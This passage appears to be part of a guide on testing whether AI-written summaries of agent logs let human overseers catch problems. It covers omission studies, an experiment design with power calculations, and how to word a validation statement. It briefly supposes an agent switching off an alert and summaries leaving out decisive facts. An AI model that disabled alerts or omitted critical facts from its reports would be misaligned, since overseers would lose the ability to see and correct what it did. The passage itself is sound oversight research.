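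Readers who saw only the summaries written for clicks scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the studies. When readers could click through to the full materials, only 20% to 25% did. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* gives the example of a broccoli compound that slowed the growth of cancer cells in mice. Without the words "in mice", the finding sounds far more relevant to human health. These readers were also more likely to believe, usually wrongly, that doctors' official advice matched the findings.

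This is good evidence that a summary can mislead people without containing a false sentence, and that most readers won't look further. It doesn't isolate the effect of omission, though, because the summaries written for attention also differed in style and contained new material. The readers were members of the public, who have less reason to check than an overseer does.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) comes closer to measuring the right outcome, but its reader was an AI model. It examines how users' stored preferences can lead an AI to omit critical information from its answers. The AI reader made harmful or uninformed plans in 20% of cases at baseline and at most 23% in the other conditions. The paper explains that a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, and calls human readers "the open question". General knowledge would help much less with agent records, since a reader couldn't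 use it to work out that a particular agent switched off an alert on Tuesday.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on other ways of alerting people to AI errors, such as disclaimers, highlighting and descriptions of an AI's typical failures. Such measures can make people reject more wrong answers without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several measures that reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept correct answers.

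General warnings may also fail to help. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it as such. They were already sceptical of the summaries, but didn't notice the effect on them.

### Testing the overseer's decision

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that medical AI should be judged by whether people's interaction with it supports appropriate decisions. It cites a study in which people assisted by a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources. An oversight team can apply the same standard by comparing overseers' decisions with and without the AI summary, on real cases with known answers.

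In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight doctors answered 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients they had only the full records, and for others they also had an AI summary. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was 86.7% with summaries and 88.1% without, not a significant difference. But each condition had only about 30 questionnaires, and a rough calculation puts the summaries' effect on accuracy between a five-point loss and a three-point gain, so the study didn't show that the summaries were harmless.

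An overseer's test should also separate omissions from facts that the reader overlooks. Let c be the share of problem records whose summaries include the decisive fact. Let d₁ be the share of problems that overseers catch when the summary includes it, and d₀ the share they catch when it doesn't. Then

share of problems caught = c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₀

If c is 95%, d₁ is 70% and d₀ is 20%, overseers catch 67.5% of the problems. A perfect summariser would raise this only to 70%. Helping overseers respond to 90% of the decisive facts already in the summaries would raise it to 86.5%.

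The following design measures both d₁ and d₀:

1. Collect 72 agent records that contain a serious problem and 72 that don't. Two experts read the full records and agree on the right decision for each.
2. Prepare three versions of each problem case: the record alone, the record with a summary that includes the decisive fact, and the record with the same summary minus that fact. Harmless cases need only the first two kinds, with an ordinary summary in the second.
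3. Give each of 36 overseers 24 cases, half of them with a problem. Assign the versions at random but in equal numbers, and never show anyone the same case twice.
4. Allow up to 20 minutes per case in every condition. Ask for a decision, such as whether to suspend the agent, and the reason for it.
5. Compare the share of problems caught, the share of harmless agents wrongly suspended, and the time taken.

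Each overseer sees four problem cases in each version, so the team gets 144 decisions per version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 60% to 40%, this gives 95 decisions per version. The extra half is needed because decisions by the same person, or about the same record, aren't independent. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take 385 decisions per version before that allowance. The test would occupy each overseer for up to eight hours, so a small team may have to settle for detecting large effects. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it could accept, and should not treat a non-significant result as proof that the summaries are safe.

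The team then takes c from its ordinary omission test and uses the formula to estimate how well overseers would do with the real summariser. It can't use the test summaries for this, because it removed the fact from half of those written for problem cases.

Overall accuracy can hide the harm from relying on AI when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 paired decisions by 46 doctors, whose invitations did not mention that some of the AI's answers or citations were wrong. According to the title, the doctors became more accurate but also relied on the AI when they shouldn't have. Overseers in the test likewise shouldn't know which summaries have a fact removed, though the team should explain the removals afterwards.

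*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends also tracking whether people open the sources and how confident they are. If overseers almost never open the sources, they may be doing well only because the summaries happen to be complete.

A test in which half the cases contain a problem probably overstates how well overseers catch problems in ordinary work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. A team can check for this by mixing a few test cases into several weeks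 of ordinary work, as long as nobody acts on them as real incidents.

### What to put in a validation statement

Overseers need to know how far they can rely on the summaries they read. "Validated, 98% complete" is too vague, because it could describe facts or summaries, and last month's model or today's. A better statement might read:

> In September, two security engineers compared 300 randomly chosen summaries with the full logs. Two summaries left out something that would have changed the decision to keep the agent running. At 95% confidence, up to 2.1% of that month's summaries could have such an omission. The check did not cover unlogged actions or summaries written by the model introduced on 1 October. Overseers should open the log before deciding anything that depends on permissions or security settings.

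It gives the sample, the judges, the definition of a serious omission, the result, the upper limit and the period. It also gives overseers an action to take. Where possible, the team should add the omission rate for records that contained a real problem. If the team has run the decision test, it should also report how often overseers caught the problem with and without the summary.

### Could a certificate make overseers check less?

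Overseers could check fewer records once they hear that the summaries have improved, and the improvement might not make up for the lost checking. Suppose a team cuts the rate of serious omissions from 5% to 3% and announces the result. Overseers used to open half of the records, but now they open one in ten. Even if they notice the omission whenever they open a record, undetected omissions rise from 2.5% of summaries to 2.7%.

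The user studies give some reason to think people could take a certificate as proof that a summary is accurate. Developers accept passing tests as proof, and people using an interface with green check marks were more confident in the errors they missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A caveat may not prevent this. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the checks guaranteed little, but most of the silent defects still got through.

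Overseers often have good reason to rely more on a summariser that rarely omits anything serious. Their time is limited, and a good certificate can help them spend it on records the summariser handles badly. Without the error rate, they would have to guess it from how well the summaries are written.

The team should therefore publish the figures but not put a badge or green tick on each summary. It could instead note what the check did not cover, with a link to the relevant part of the log. In the web-agent studies, participants particularly valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

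A team can test whether this works for its own overseers. In the design above, it could show the validation statement to only 18 of the 36 overseers, then compare how often each group opens the records and how often it catches the problem when the summary omits the decisive fact. With groups that small, the test would reliably detect only a large effect. If opening rates typically vary by 25 percentage points from one person to the next, the groups would have to differ by about 23 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
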